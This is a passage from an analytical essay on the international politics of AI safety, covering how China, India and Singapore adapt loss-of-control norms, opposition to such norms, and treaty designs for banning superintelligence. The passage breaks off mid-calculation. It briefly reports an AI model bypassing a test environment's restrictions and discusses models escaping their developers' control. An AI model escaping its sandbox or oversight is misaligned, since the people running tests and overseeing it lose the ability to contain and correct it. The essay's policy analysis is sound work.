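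Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said that China sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026)). Xi and Donald Trump were due to discuss AI on 24 September, three days after the call appeared. China has little reason to make promises to Finland and Norway before it bargains with the United States, its main rival, particularly when the United States has not signed either.

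On 15 September Guo sounded more conciliatory, saying that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone (Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026)). At the Security Council, Ambassador Fu Cong called AI "a shared asset for all humanity". The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) adds that China wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation. This is largely proactive contestation in Wiener's terms, since China accepts the principle but disputes who should apply it.

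Amodei called for a global pause or slowdown that included China. Euronews' *China says it backs global framework for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 December that Beijing had since agreed again that AI must stay safe and under control. That agreement does not commit China to a pause.

### Real adaptation or strategic wording?

Chinese experts may have come to believe that AI is dangerous and fitted that concern into their own system, or the government may be using the language of safety to look responsible, embarrass the United States and attract developing countries. China's statements alone cannot show which explanation is right. David Capie studied the responsibility to protect, the norm that states must protect people from mass atrocities, in Southeast Asia. Some governments there spoke of sovereignty as a responsibility, but Capie found few signs that local actors were driving the norm's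 reception and concluded that they had not localized it.

China does better on Capie's test. Chinese specialists wrote the frameworks, and an existing institution took on a new task, which Acharya counts as a sign of localization. Each version has also described loss of control more specifically, in documents meant for Chinese engineers as well as foreigners. In joint guidelines on AI agents issued in May 2026, the internet regulator asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and named "operational loss of control" as a risk.

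Some evidence also supports the strategic reading. In their reported September statements, neither Guo nor Fu proposed a specific limit on AI, and Chinese officials seem more willing to discuss the dangers of American AI than those of Chinese AI. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that models from Anthropic and OpenAI threatened China's critical infrastructure. A month earlier, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

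| What to watch | If the adaptation is real | If the wording is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Developers must show they can control the most capable models | Loss of control stays in voluntary guidance |
| Incidents | Regulators investigate escapes by Chinese models and publish the results | Officials discuss mainly American incidents |
| Business | A Chinese company has to delay a release after a failed control test | Only content problems delay releases |
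| Diplomacy | China proposes a specific limit and a way to check it | China endorses control in general and rejects each specific text |

China's content rules show how its government treats a norm it takes seriously. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have been subject to binding rules since 2023. Under a 2024 document from the standards committee TC260, they keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on prohibited content, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The committee set no comparable pass mark for self-replication or deception, partly because such tests are harder to design and partly because the Communist Party has cared about controlling content for longer.

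The evidence suggests that China is really adapting a safety norm, though a weaker one than the campaigners want. Chinese experts seem to take loss of control seriously as a risk to manage. Diplomats use their work to China's advantage, but that does not make the experts insincere. A binding law would change this assessment most. In August, Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

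### India: safety as access and usefulness

India signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 but neither of the autumn 2026 texts. When it hosted the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, its government reorganised the agenda around three guiding principles, or "sutras" (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups, or "chakras", only one of which covered safety.

India's grafting of AI safety norms onto local ideas went beyond the use of Sanskrit names. Over the past fifteen years, India has built digital identity and payment systems that reach most of its population, and many Indians consider them a national success. Officials present computing power and data in the same way, as public infrastructure that should be cheap and open to everyone. A country with this experience is likely to see the concentration of AI in a few foreign companies primarily as a problem of access.

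The Indian government's AI guidelines of November 2025 followed the same approach. The drafters took seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", from a report for the country's central bank, which gave the principles a respected domestic origin. They saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage and preferred to apply existing laws.

At the summit, Indian and foreign AI companies promised to share aggregated information about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings. At the earlier summit in Seoul, companies had promised to define intolerable risks. Testing in Indian languages improves safety because safeguards that work in English can fail in Hindi or Tamil. But it protects users from models that work badly for them, and does much less to address the risk of a model escaping its developers' control.

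India makes binding rules when the harm is visible. Days before the summit, the government required platforms to label AI-generated images and recordings, and shortened the deadline for removing unlawful material to three hours after an official order. So far India has localized protection for users of AI but pruned most of the concern about loss of control. Under Acharya's conditions, a norm that has lost its core has not been localized, so India has probably not localized red lines.

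### Singapore: a meeting place for rivals

Singapore signed the September call. It has no frontier AI company, but it has made itself a meeting place for researchers from larger countries. In April 2025 it brought together scientists from American companies, Chinese institutions and elsewhere, who agreed on priorities for safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, includes a section on assessing the risk of loss of control.

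Research fits Southeast Asia's habit of voluntary cooperation, because rivals can agree to study a danger without accepting a limit, much as adversaries could join the ASEAN Regional Forum without accepting inspections. ASEAN's 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary, and so is Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents. Singapore has also added local concerns to an agenda set abroad. In late 2024 it had people from nine Asian countries test language models for cultural bias, partly in their own languages.

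Singapore's approach comes closer to localization than India's does. Its government uses its own experts, supports a national AI safety institute and keeps loss of control on the agenda, but it has left out prohibition. Singapore's interests also weigh against prohibition, because a small trading state depends on good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and strict limits on advanced computing would hurt its data centre industry.

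States can support both the September call and the Chinese-led Shanghai organisation, as Kazakhstan does. The Straits Times reported that Singapore, which signed the call, was also considering an invitation to join the organisation. If it accepts, it could press the organisation to take up the evaluation and verification that the call asks for.

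## Organised opposition to a norm and the decline of norms

China and Singapore reshape AI safety norms to suit themselves. Other opponents would prefer to have no such norms. In the United States, these opponents include White House officials and some of the technology industry's richest investors, who spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. The norm life cycle barely accounts for such opposition, and political scientists consider this one of its main faults.

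### Criticisms of the life cycle, and a defence

*Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (Bloomfield, 2015) argues that early research on norms concentrated on successful campaigns and overlooked norms that stayed the same. Because scholars mostly studied resistance where it was failing, it looked normal for resistance to fail.

The early models also describe movement only towards acceptance. In the spiral model, for example, a government under pressure can deny, stall or crack down, but it never has a serious moral argument of its own. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, add that conflict largely disappears from the life cycle after the tipping point, as if everyone by then agreed on what the norm meant. Yet people keep revising norms they have accepted. Gender equality meant something very different forty years ago.

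Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that completing the norm life cycle "is not an inevitable process", that many norms never reach a tipping point, and that every new norm has to compete with older ones. Other scholars have used their model to explain why norms fail. Bailey (2008) applied it to the norm against commercial whaling, which did not take hold because it was ambiguous, lacked a supporting epistemic community and clashed with other norms.

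This is a good defence against the charge that the model makes progress inevitable. The model is weaker on opponents, because Finnemore and Sikkink explain who drives each stage, why and how, but give no comparable account of who resists.

### The advantages of norm antipreneurs

Bloomfield uses the term "norm antipreneur" for an actor that defends the existing order against a proposed norm. The term is meant to be neutral, since some proposed norms deserve to fail.

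Antipreneurs' first advantage is that the status quo is the default. Bloomfield draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who found that people usually keep an old idea unless it fails catastrophically. Even then, the old idea tends to survive if no credible replacement is ready.

The burden of proof also falls on reformers. They must show that the present order does harm and that their norm would work better, whereas an antipreneur needs to rebut only one of these claims. Opponents of a superintelligence ban can call the danger exaggerated or, if that fails, call the ban unworkable.

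Finally, many institutions give antipreneurs a veto or something close to it. The International Whaling Commission needs three-quarters of the votes to change its catch quotas, a rule that at first protected the whalers. Their opponents brought in new members, and the commission grew from 17 states in 1979 to 39 in 1982, when it voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. The same rule has protected the moratorium ever since. By 2015 the commission had 89 members, split about evenly, so Japan would have needed roughly 89 new members on its side to overturn the moratorium. (Bloomfield says about 45, but that would give the whalers only two-thirds of the votes.) Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

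These advantages are greatest when treaties or long practice have entrenched the existing order. Mills and Bloomfield (2017), in *African Resistance to the International Criminal Court*, tested the concept on governments that had turned against the court and found that it had "some, but limited, utility". The concept probably fits AI only in part too. Software developers have long been free to build what they like, and the UN Charter protects national sovereignty, but no treaty protects a right to build superintelligence.

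Some opponents of a norm make concessions to keep most of what they have, and Bloomfield calls them creative resisters. After the 2008 financial crisis, some global banks fought new rules outright, while accounting firms and rating agencies resisted more subtly, for example by promoting "moral" financial products. Governments adjusted the system rather than replacing it. An AI company that supports incident reporting but opposes any limit on development takes a similar position, though it may sincerely believe that reporting is enough.

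### How an established norm weakens

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm stable as long as compliance is fairly high and people still recognise breaches as breaches. It erodes when breaches become common and nobody condemns them any more.

Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues later compared six cases in *International Norm Disputes* (2023), including the modern ban on torture and, from earlier centuries, states' acceptance of the transatlantic slave trade. Attacks on a norm's validity again did more damage than disputes over its application. Norms stayed robust through disputes over application as long as those disputes did not become permanent. In the four modern cases, challengers moved on to attacking the norm itself because they thought international institutions were treating them unfairly. In the two historical cases, the challengers' power mattered more.

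Bloomfield doubts that disputes over application are harmless to a new norm, because a new norm needs precedents to grow stronger. An opponent can endorse the norm and then argue in each case that it does not apply. A government could do this indefinitely with human control of AI, by agreeing that people must stay in control and then declaring each new model to be under control.

Norms can also weaken without any public dispute. In *Norms*, Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026) describe research by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, which found that armies can create norms simply by developing, testing and using autonomous weapons. These practices may contradict what governments say in public and still come to define what is appropriate. If AI companies keep training stronger models after each escape from a test environment, that too may come to seem normal.

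Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that norms seldom disappear completely. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had declared dead or dying, including the ban on torture and the rule that states must declare war. They found that states had modified or replaced these norms, or no longer needed them.

### The withdrawals from the landmine treaty

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the landmine treaty to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" against the threat from Russia, according to JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland and Poland early in 2026. No state had left the treaty before, as MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) notes. Abramson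 (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann measure a norm's robustness with four indicators, which Dal Mastio and Panizza summarise. The table applies them to the landmine ban.

| Indicator | Evidence in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Acceptance in treaties and debate | 162 parties, down from 166: five left and Lebanon joined |
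| Reactions of others to violations | The parties ruled that Ukraine could not suspend the treaty, as it had tried to do |
| Compliance | Monitors found that Ukraine, still a party, had used mines |
| Implementation | Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines |

The norm has weakened, but more than four-fifths of the world's states are still bound by the treaty. The remaining parties expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, said this was too mild.

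Casualty figures are a poor guide to the effect of the withdrawals. Mines and other unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024. But the first withdrawals took effect only in the last days of 2025, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) shows that about half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the treaty.

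The United States also changed its position in December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the previous administration's restrictions and allowed American forces to use some types of mine anywhere in the world. The country had never joined the treaty, but it had largely refrained from using mines and had stopped making new ones, which campaigners could cite as proof that the norm influenced countries outside it.

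The landmine ban spread quickly without the great powers, but the withdrawals show the risk of proceeding without them. Five democracies observed the ban for years, then left when a neighbour that had never accepted it became more dangerous. Members of an AI treaty without the United States or China could be tempted to leave for the same reason, and a ban on superintelligence would survive far fewer withdrawals than the landmine ban has.

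### Three rival norms

American officials who oppose limits on AI often appeal to their own norm that a responsible government makes sure its country wins the technological race. Anyone who holds this norm will see slowing down as a failure of duty. According to Transformer, in October 2025 the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering" for warning about the risks, and the science adviser Michael Kratsios dismissed existential risk.

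The opponents' best argument is that somebody will build the most powerful AI anyway, so if the United States stops, China will build it. Campaigners answer that they want a ban on both countries, and that neither would win by being the first to build an AI nobody can control. How convincing this answer is depends on how likely loss of control and Chinese dominance each seem. An official who thinks the first very unlikely and the second quite likely can understand the campaigners' argument and still prefer to race.

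Much of the technology industry defends the freedom to innovate. The investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) makes the case in strong terms. It argues that slowing AI leads to deaths it could have prevented, and calls these deaths a form of murder. This is a serious argument, because deaths from the lack of a treatment matter as much as deaths from an accident. Campaigners reply that a ban on superintelligence would not affect existing AI or specialised medical systems. That would preserve many of the benefits, but perhaps not all, because a more general system might find cures that specialised ones miss.

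National sovereignty is the oldest of the three rival norms and the only one backed by a treaty. Trump used it when he called international control of AI a "globalist scheme", and China uses it to insist on each country's right to develop AI. The strongest argument for it is that voters can remove their own government but not an international inspector, and that countries which are already ahead would write the rules. Campaigners can answer that states use their sovereignty whenever they sign a treaty, and that the United States already admits international inspectors to its chemical plants. They can also argue that an AI system that escaped control in one country could act in others without their consent.

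Opponents have defeated norm entrepreneurs before by appealing to sovereignty. Bloomfield describes how activists campaigned for global labour standards to protect workers in poor countries. Opponents, mainly in those countries, called the standards protectionism imposed by the North on the South, and the campaign largely failed. AI campaigners are open to the same charge wherever a red line would keep poorer countries from catching up.

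### Industry money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's tracker of political spending shows that Andreessen gave $12.5 million on one day in February.

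The network's strategist, Zac Moffatt, told Fox News that it wants a "national regulatory framework". NOTUS calls the phrase an industry euphemism for blocking state AI laws, which Congress twice declined to do in 2025. The network's best argument is that fifty different state laws would burden small developers more than large ones. Supporters of safeguards can reasonably answer that Congress should pass a national law with real limits before it removes the states' rules.

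The industry's opponents also had money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. The industry's network had raised more, but in late June Fortune (2026) put spending by "pro-innovation" groups at $22 million, compared with nearly $28 million by "pro-safety" groups.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on his race. Bores lost in June.

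Leading the Future then became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the industry's change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. The industry's biggest bet in the general election lost, as did most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts $250 million in combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI groups and finds that most of the money spent in competitive races backed losing candidates.

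Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it was not a neutral observer. Candidates lose for many reasons, and legislators who saw what happened to Bores may still hesitate to write a similar law. The spending also mostly concerned safety rules and state laws. A Congress less afraid of the industry could pass such rules and still have no interest in banning superintelligence.

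### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Some of the sharpest critics of the extinction warnings want more regulation of AI. In Bloomfield's terms they are competitor entrepreneurs, who want change but prefer a different norm, rather than antipreneurs. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored real ones, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

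Their best argument is that focusing on a future machine with a will of its own lets the companies that build today's systems avoid responsibility. It makes them look like worried guardians and draws attention away from what they are doing to people now. Talk of superintelligence also flatters the companies by making their products seem almost all-powerful.

Campaigners can cite experiments by Hoes and Gilardi in which headlines about catastrophe did not make readers less worried about immediate harms. But those experiments measured readers' concern, and the critics are at least as worried about how governments spend their time and money. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the government had dropped bias as a subject of the renamed institute's work.

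The record of lawmaking is better evidence for the campaigners, because it does not show that warnings of extinction are drawing legislators away from present harms. The EU's prohibitions, such as those on social scoring and sexual deepfakes, concern harms that people already suffer, whereas no state has banned superintelligence.

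## Global prohibition regimes and a ban on superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence would have to stop everybody who might build it, including developers in countries that never agreed to it. Research on norms is better at explaining how states come to accept such a rule than how they enforce it on people who would rather break it. The political scientist Ethan Nadelmann studied both in *Global prohibition regimes* (1990). A global prohibition regime is the set of international norms, laws and police practices that outlaws an activity everywhere. Nadelmann asked how piracy, slave trading, counterfeiting and drug trafficking became crimes almost everywhere, and why governments suppressed some of them far better than others.

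### From legal business to crime

Most of the regimes went through four or five stages, and the regime against the Atlantic slave trade went through all five. The reading notes *Nadelman* (2008) quote the description of these stages at length.

1. Most societies treat the activity as legal, at least when it harms certain groups, and states often take part. In the late eighteenth century, British ships carried more enslaved Africans than those of any other country.
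2. Religious groups, legal scholars and other campaigners redefine the activity as an evil, and governments gradually withdraw from it. Quakers and evangelical Christians led the British campaign from the 1780s.
3. Campaigners demand that every state outlaw the activity. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then pressed other governments for treaties.
4. Criminal laws and police action follow in much of the world. The Royal Navy patrolled the West African coast, and in 1850 its warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships.
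5. In some cases, the activity survives only on a small scale and in obscure places. The Atlantic trade ended in the 1860s.

Nadelmann found two main reasons why states build global prohibition regimes. Criminals who cross borders are hard to catch, even when two countries' police work together. Some people also condemn the prohibited activity for reasons other than money or power, including compassion, religious belief, fear and prejudice.

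The mix of self-interest and sentiment behind prohibitions varies. Governments outlawed counterfeiting mostly out of self-interest, because every state that issues money loses when others forge it. In 1925 a group of Hungarians that included the national police chief was caught forging French banknotes, and the scandal led to an international convention in 1929. The American campaign against opium owed more to sentiment. Missionaries pitied Chinese addicts, while other supporters disliked Chinese immigrants.

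Powerful states have mattered in every case. Nadelmann observes that global regimes tend to copy the criminal laws of dominant states. Britain fought two wars in the nineteenth century that kept China open to opium, and a global regime against the drug formed only after the United States pushed for one. Alcohol and tobacco, which Europeans and Americans enjoyed, stayed legal.

A ban on superintelligence is somewhere between the second and third stages, since campaigners are demanding a treaty but no government has outlawed developing it. Nadelmann's cases suggest that the most important next step would be a domestic law in the United States or China, rather than another international declaration. Britain could press other countries to give up the slave trade because it had already given up its own, which had been the largest.

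### Why navies ended piracy but police did not end drug trafficking

Nadelmann argues that a prohibition regime's success depends on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement, as well as on commitment and money. Prohibition works badly against activities that need few resources and little skill, are easy to hide, seldom come to police attention, and meet a strong demand that nothing else can satisfy.

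| Activity | Resources and skill | Ease of hiding | Who reports it | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piracy | A ship, a crew, a friendly port | Low | Victims, shipowners, insurers | Weak once states stopped hiring pirates | Mostly suppressed |
| Atlantic slave trade | Ships, capital, coastal depots | Low to medium | Naval patrols, informers | Strong while plantations used slaves | Suppressed after about sixty years |
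| Counterfeiting | Once skilled engravers, now much less | High for printing, low for spending | Shops and banks | Weak, since few people knowingly accept fakes | Kept small |
| Drug trafficking | Farmland, simple chemistry | High | Hardly anyone, since buyers and sellers both consent | Strong and persistent | Not suppressed |

The slave trade shows that strong demand can sustain a banned trade for a long time, even when the world's most powerful navy is trying to stop it. About a quarter of the Africans shipped across the Atlantic as slaves left after Britain banned the trade in 1807. The trade ended only when the governments of the importing countries also turned against it.

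Counterfeiting is the most encouraging case for anyone who wants to control a technology. Colour copiers made forgery much easier in the late twentieth century. Central banks then got manufacturers to build in functions that detect banknotes and block copies of them, so the police did not have to watch every copier. Adobe added a similar function to Photoshop.

Drug control was also less strict at first. Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter found in *Change is Possible* that the international system concentrated on supply from the start, but until 1961 relied mainly on regulation rather than prohibition. Governments licensed the trade in opiates and tried to limit it to medical needs. A comparable regime for AI would license large training runs before anybody tried to ban them.

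### Could states enforce a ban on superintelligence?

The most detailed plan for enforcing a ban on superintelligence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everybody. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the plan, is a complete draft treaty with a commentary on how each article would work.

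Superintelligence differs greatly from heroin in the resources and skill needed to produce it. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them. Three companies dominate the market for the specialized memory the chips need. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict. Training a frontier model also takes an enormous amount of computation, usually measured in floating-point operations, or single calculations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ of them to train Grok 4 in 2025.

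The number of chips is growing very quickly, however. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled within a year to 115.8 billion dollars, about 93% of it from data centres. The MIRI draft would require governments to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. At that price, Nvidia's data centre sales from a single quarter would pay for more than 200,000 clusters of that size.

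Training is also getting cheaper. Past improvements in algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. The effect on enforcement is easy to calculate, because training time is the number of operations divided by the number of chips, their speed and the share of that speed actually used:

time = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which the MIRI draft prohibits training. After two more years of algorithmic progress at the old rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in under three months. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware. They dislike restricting research, but they expect that ordinary home computers would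 otherwise eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anybody could or should monitor those.

Larger data centres are easier to detect. Scher and colleagues think that those with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their buildings and power consumption, and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Coming up with a better algorithm does not require a building. Data centres do stay in one place, however, and Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political problems mainly with verifying mobile devices such as weapons. He describes workable ways to verify some AI agreements.

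Downloadable models weaken enforcement further, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. On 3 December 2026, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is probably wider. Even so, somebody who wanted to evade a ban could start from a very capable model.

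The MIRI draft would let people keep using such models but would prohibit training them further with more than 10²³ operations. This limit looks hard to enforce, because by the formula above 16 H100s would exceed it in about ten weeks, and a cluster of that size does not need to be registered. Governments could require smaller clusters to be registered, but they would then have to find many more of them.

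Illegal training would also resemble a drug deal in that everyone directly involved, including the company, its investors and its customers, would expect to gain. But the project would need many more people than a drug deal, and some of them might have doubts. MIRI's draft protects whistleblowers and gives inspectors the right to interview researchers. MIRI also suggests asylum for people who expose violations, and funded jobs in safer research for former AI developers, which would make those developers more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

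Demand is probably the greatest obstacle to a ban. Most business customers want software that does a job well, and existing or specialised AI could satisfy many of them, much as new refrigerants replaced those that damaged the ozone layer. The MIRI draft allows such uses, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and industrial automation. But a government that believes superintelligence will decide the next war has no substitute for it. It would protect the development of superintelligence, as Elizabeth I protected piracy when she took a share of Francis Drake's plunder.

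As long as frontier training needs large data centres, a ban on superintelligence would be about as enforceable as the ban on piracy, if the great powers wanted to enforce it. If small hidden clusters could do the training, enforcement would be much more like drug control. A ban on superintelligence would also have to meet a higher standard than the ban on piracy, because governments regard piracy as suppressed even though pirates still attack some ships every year.

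### Defining a thing that nobody has built

A ban on superintelligence has to define the term, but nobody has such a system to examine. The MIRI draft covers any AI intelligent enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition describes what campaigners fear, but inspectors could not safely test whether an AI meets it.

Scher and colleagues' treaty therefore treats anyone who trains AI without permission and beyond the limits as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their real purpose. Many countries' drug laws similarly presume that a person caught with more than a certain amount meant to sell it.

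The treaty's limit on computing power, like any such limit, would also apply to some harmless projects. The limit is 10²⁴ operations, about one five-hundredth of what was used to train Grok 4, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it by mid-2025. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology, but an official would have to approve each kind of activity.

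States banned blinding laser weapons before armies used them widely. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had argued against the weapons for years, and eye specialists had described the injuries they would cause. By 1995 the American and Chinese militaries had such lasers available or in development. In October of that year, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol against them by consensus. The parties have since failed to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same forum.

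The protocol is very narrow. It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, so they gave up little. As Scher and colleagues point out, the protocol does not stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. That was acceptable for lasers because they blind people only when used.

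The attempt to ban human cloning was less successful, even though hardly any government defended cloning to produce babies. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN convention to ban it. The United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban cloning human embryos for medical research, but Britain, Belgium and others refused. In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. The Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration in March 2005, with 84 states in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining.

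Technical differences, as much as political ones, explain why governments agreed to ban blinding lasers but not human cloning. A laser designed to blind is a different device from a range finder, so negotiators could ban one and keep the other. Cloning for research and cloning for pregnancy both begin by creating an embryo in the same way, and governments that opposed cloning babies could not agree on whether to ban that shared step.

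Superintelligence is closer to cloning in this respect. Developers would pursue it with the same methods they use to improve an ordinary assistant, and nobody knows where the boundary between the two lies. The MIRI draft would restrict research on more efficient chips, training spread over many sites and better general training methods. Governments that agree nobody should build an uncontrollable AI could easily deadlock over those restrictions.

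No cloned baby is known to have been born, although no global treaty bans human reproductive cloning. Many countries have banned it under national law, the procedure is dangerous, and few people want it. Superintelligence would be harder to prevent without a treaty because so many companies and governments want powerful AI.

The absence of victims affects the two bans differently. Blindness is a familiar injury, so diplomats could imagine the victims before there were any. Opponents of cloning had to argue largely from human dignity, on which they disagreed. A ban on superintelligence would also be difficult to enforce, because police usually investigate after somebody has been harmed. Here they would have to punish the preparations, and a developer could always claim that the project would have been safe.

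### Two designs for a treaty

Draft treaties against superintelligence are recent. Few people had tried to write a concrete proposal before *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which combined a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development with elements of nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's draft is much more detailed and starts with the United States and China. A design published later is for middle powers and does not assume that either superpower will cooperate at first.

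| Feature | MIRI's draft | Middle-power design |
|---|---|---|
| What it targets | Any AI able to destroy humanity, plus unauthorised training and research that leads towards it | Dangerous AI research and development, with red lines for each level of danger |
| Threshold | Monitoring above 10²² operations, prohibition above 10²⁴ | Takes effect once members have 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population |
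| Verification | Registered chips, inspectors in data centres, interviews, intelligence services | Relies on a separate agreement, such as the verification articles in MIRI's draft |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, then in extreme cases cyber or military action | Joint penalties that rise from export controls to complete economic isolation, with a claimed right of self-defence |
| Non-members | No access to AI chips or the machines that make them | The main target, including the superpowers |

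In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council of the United States and China would decide by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work. Countries would have 120 days to locate their larger chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. Inspectors from both superpowers would have to give written, on-the-spot approval for any training run above 10²² operations. In an emergency, the technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the tighter limits would last only thirty days unless the council agreed to them.

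MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines a gradual path to this point. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials, notify each other of major training runs and test methods of verification before accepting any limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the final treaty would have drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI and of the American lead, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and chips. They consider the alternative worse, because without a treaty perhaps ten people or fewer would control the first superintelligence, if anyone controlled it at all.

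The draft is weakest at enforcing the ban against the United States and China, which are the two most likely violators and would also be the two judges. If either caught the other cheating, the council could not condemn the violation without the violator's consent. The accuser could still act alone, but its options against a nuclear power would be sanctions or an attack that might start a war. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and help dismantle its own ability to build superintelligence, requirements that the states most eager to leave would be the least likely to meet.

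MIRI cites North Korea to show how the world deals with a country that acquires dangerous technology against common rules. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and much of the world imposed crippling sanctions, but it still got nuclear weapons. A superintelligence treaty, unlike the nuclear regime, might not survive one such failure. MIRI argues more convincingly that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly all the chips, leaving an outsider very little to train with.

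The middle-power design doesn't have to wait for two reluctant superpowers. Its entry requirement is more sensible than a simple count of states, because a coalition of tiny countries could not meet it. The EU and India together would roughly meet both the output and population requirements, with the EU supplying most of the output and India most of the people. Once such a coalition had formed, its trade restrictions would encourage other states to join by making it more expensive to stay outside. If one superpower joined, the other would face far greater pressure to follow.

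The strongest objection is that a superpower can pressure the coalition's members one at a time. It can threaten one with tariffs and offer another military protection, until the first defections make the rest nervous. The members could punish defectors, but most governments would fear the United States or China more than the coalition. Those two countries produce over 40% of the world's output, so an embargo by a coalition with half that share would badly hurt its own members. Calling AI research an armed attack would also stretch the law of self-defence, and a military threat from middle powers against either country would hardly be credible.

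MIRI's draft better describes what a working ban would require. The middle-power design is more useful before the superpowers want a ban, though more as a source of bargaining power than as a ban itself. Its members could begin with chip exports, where a few of them have leverage, and leave aside the embargoes and the claim of self-defence.

### Moral consensus or mutual fear?

Governments might agree to ban superintelligence without believing that building it is wrong. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) rests its case on national self-interest. Even a government that doubts the danger of extinction could want a ban, because its rival might win the race.

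A simple calculation shows how much depends on which fear a government has. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 0 to it, winning the race is worth W, and a rival's victory costs L. If anybody builds superintelligence, there is a probability p that nobody can control it, which costs D. If the rival has stopped, building it alone is worth

(1 − p)W − pD

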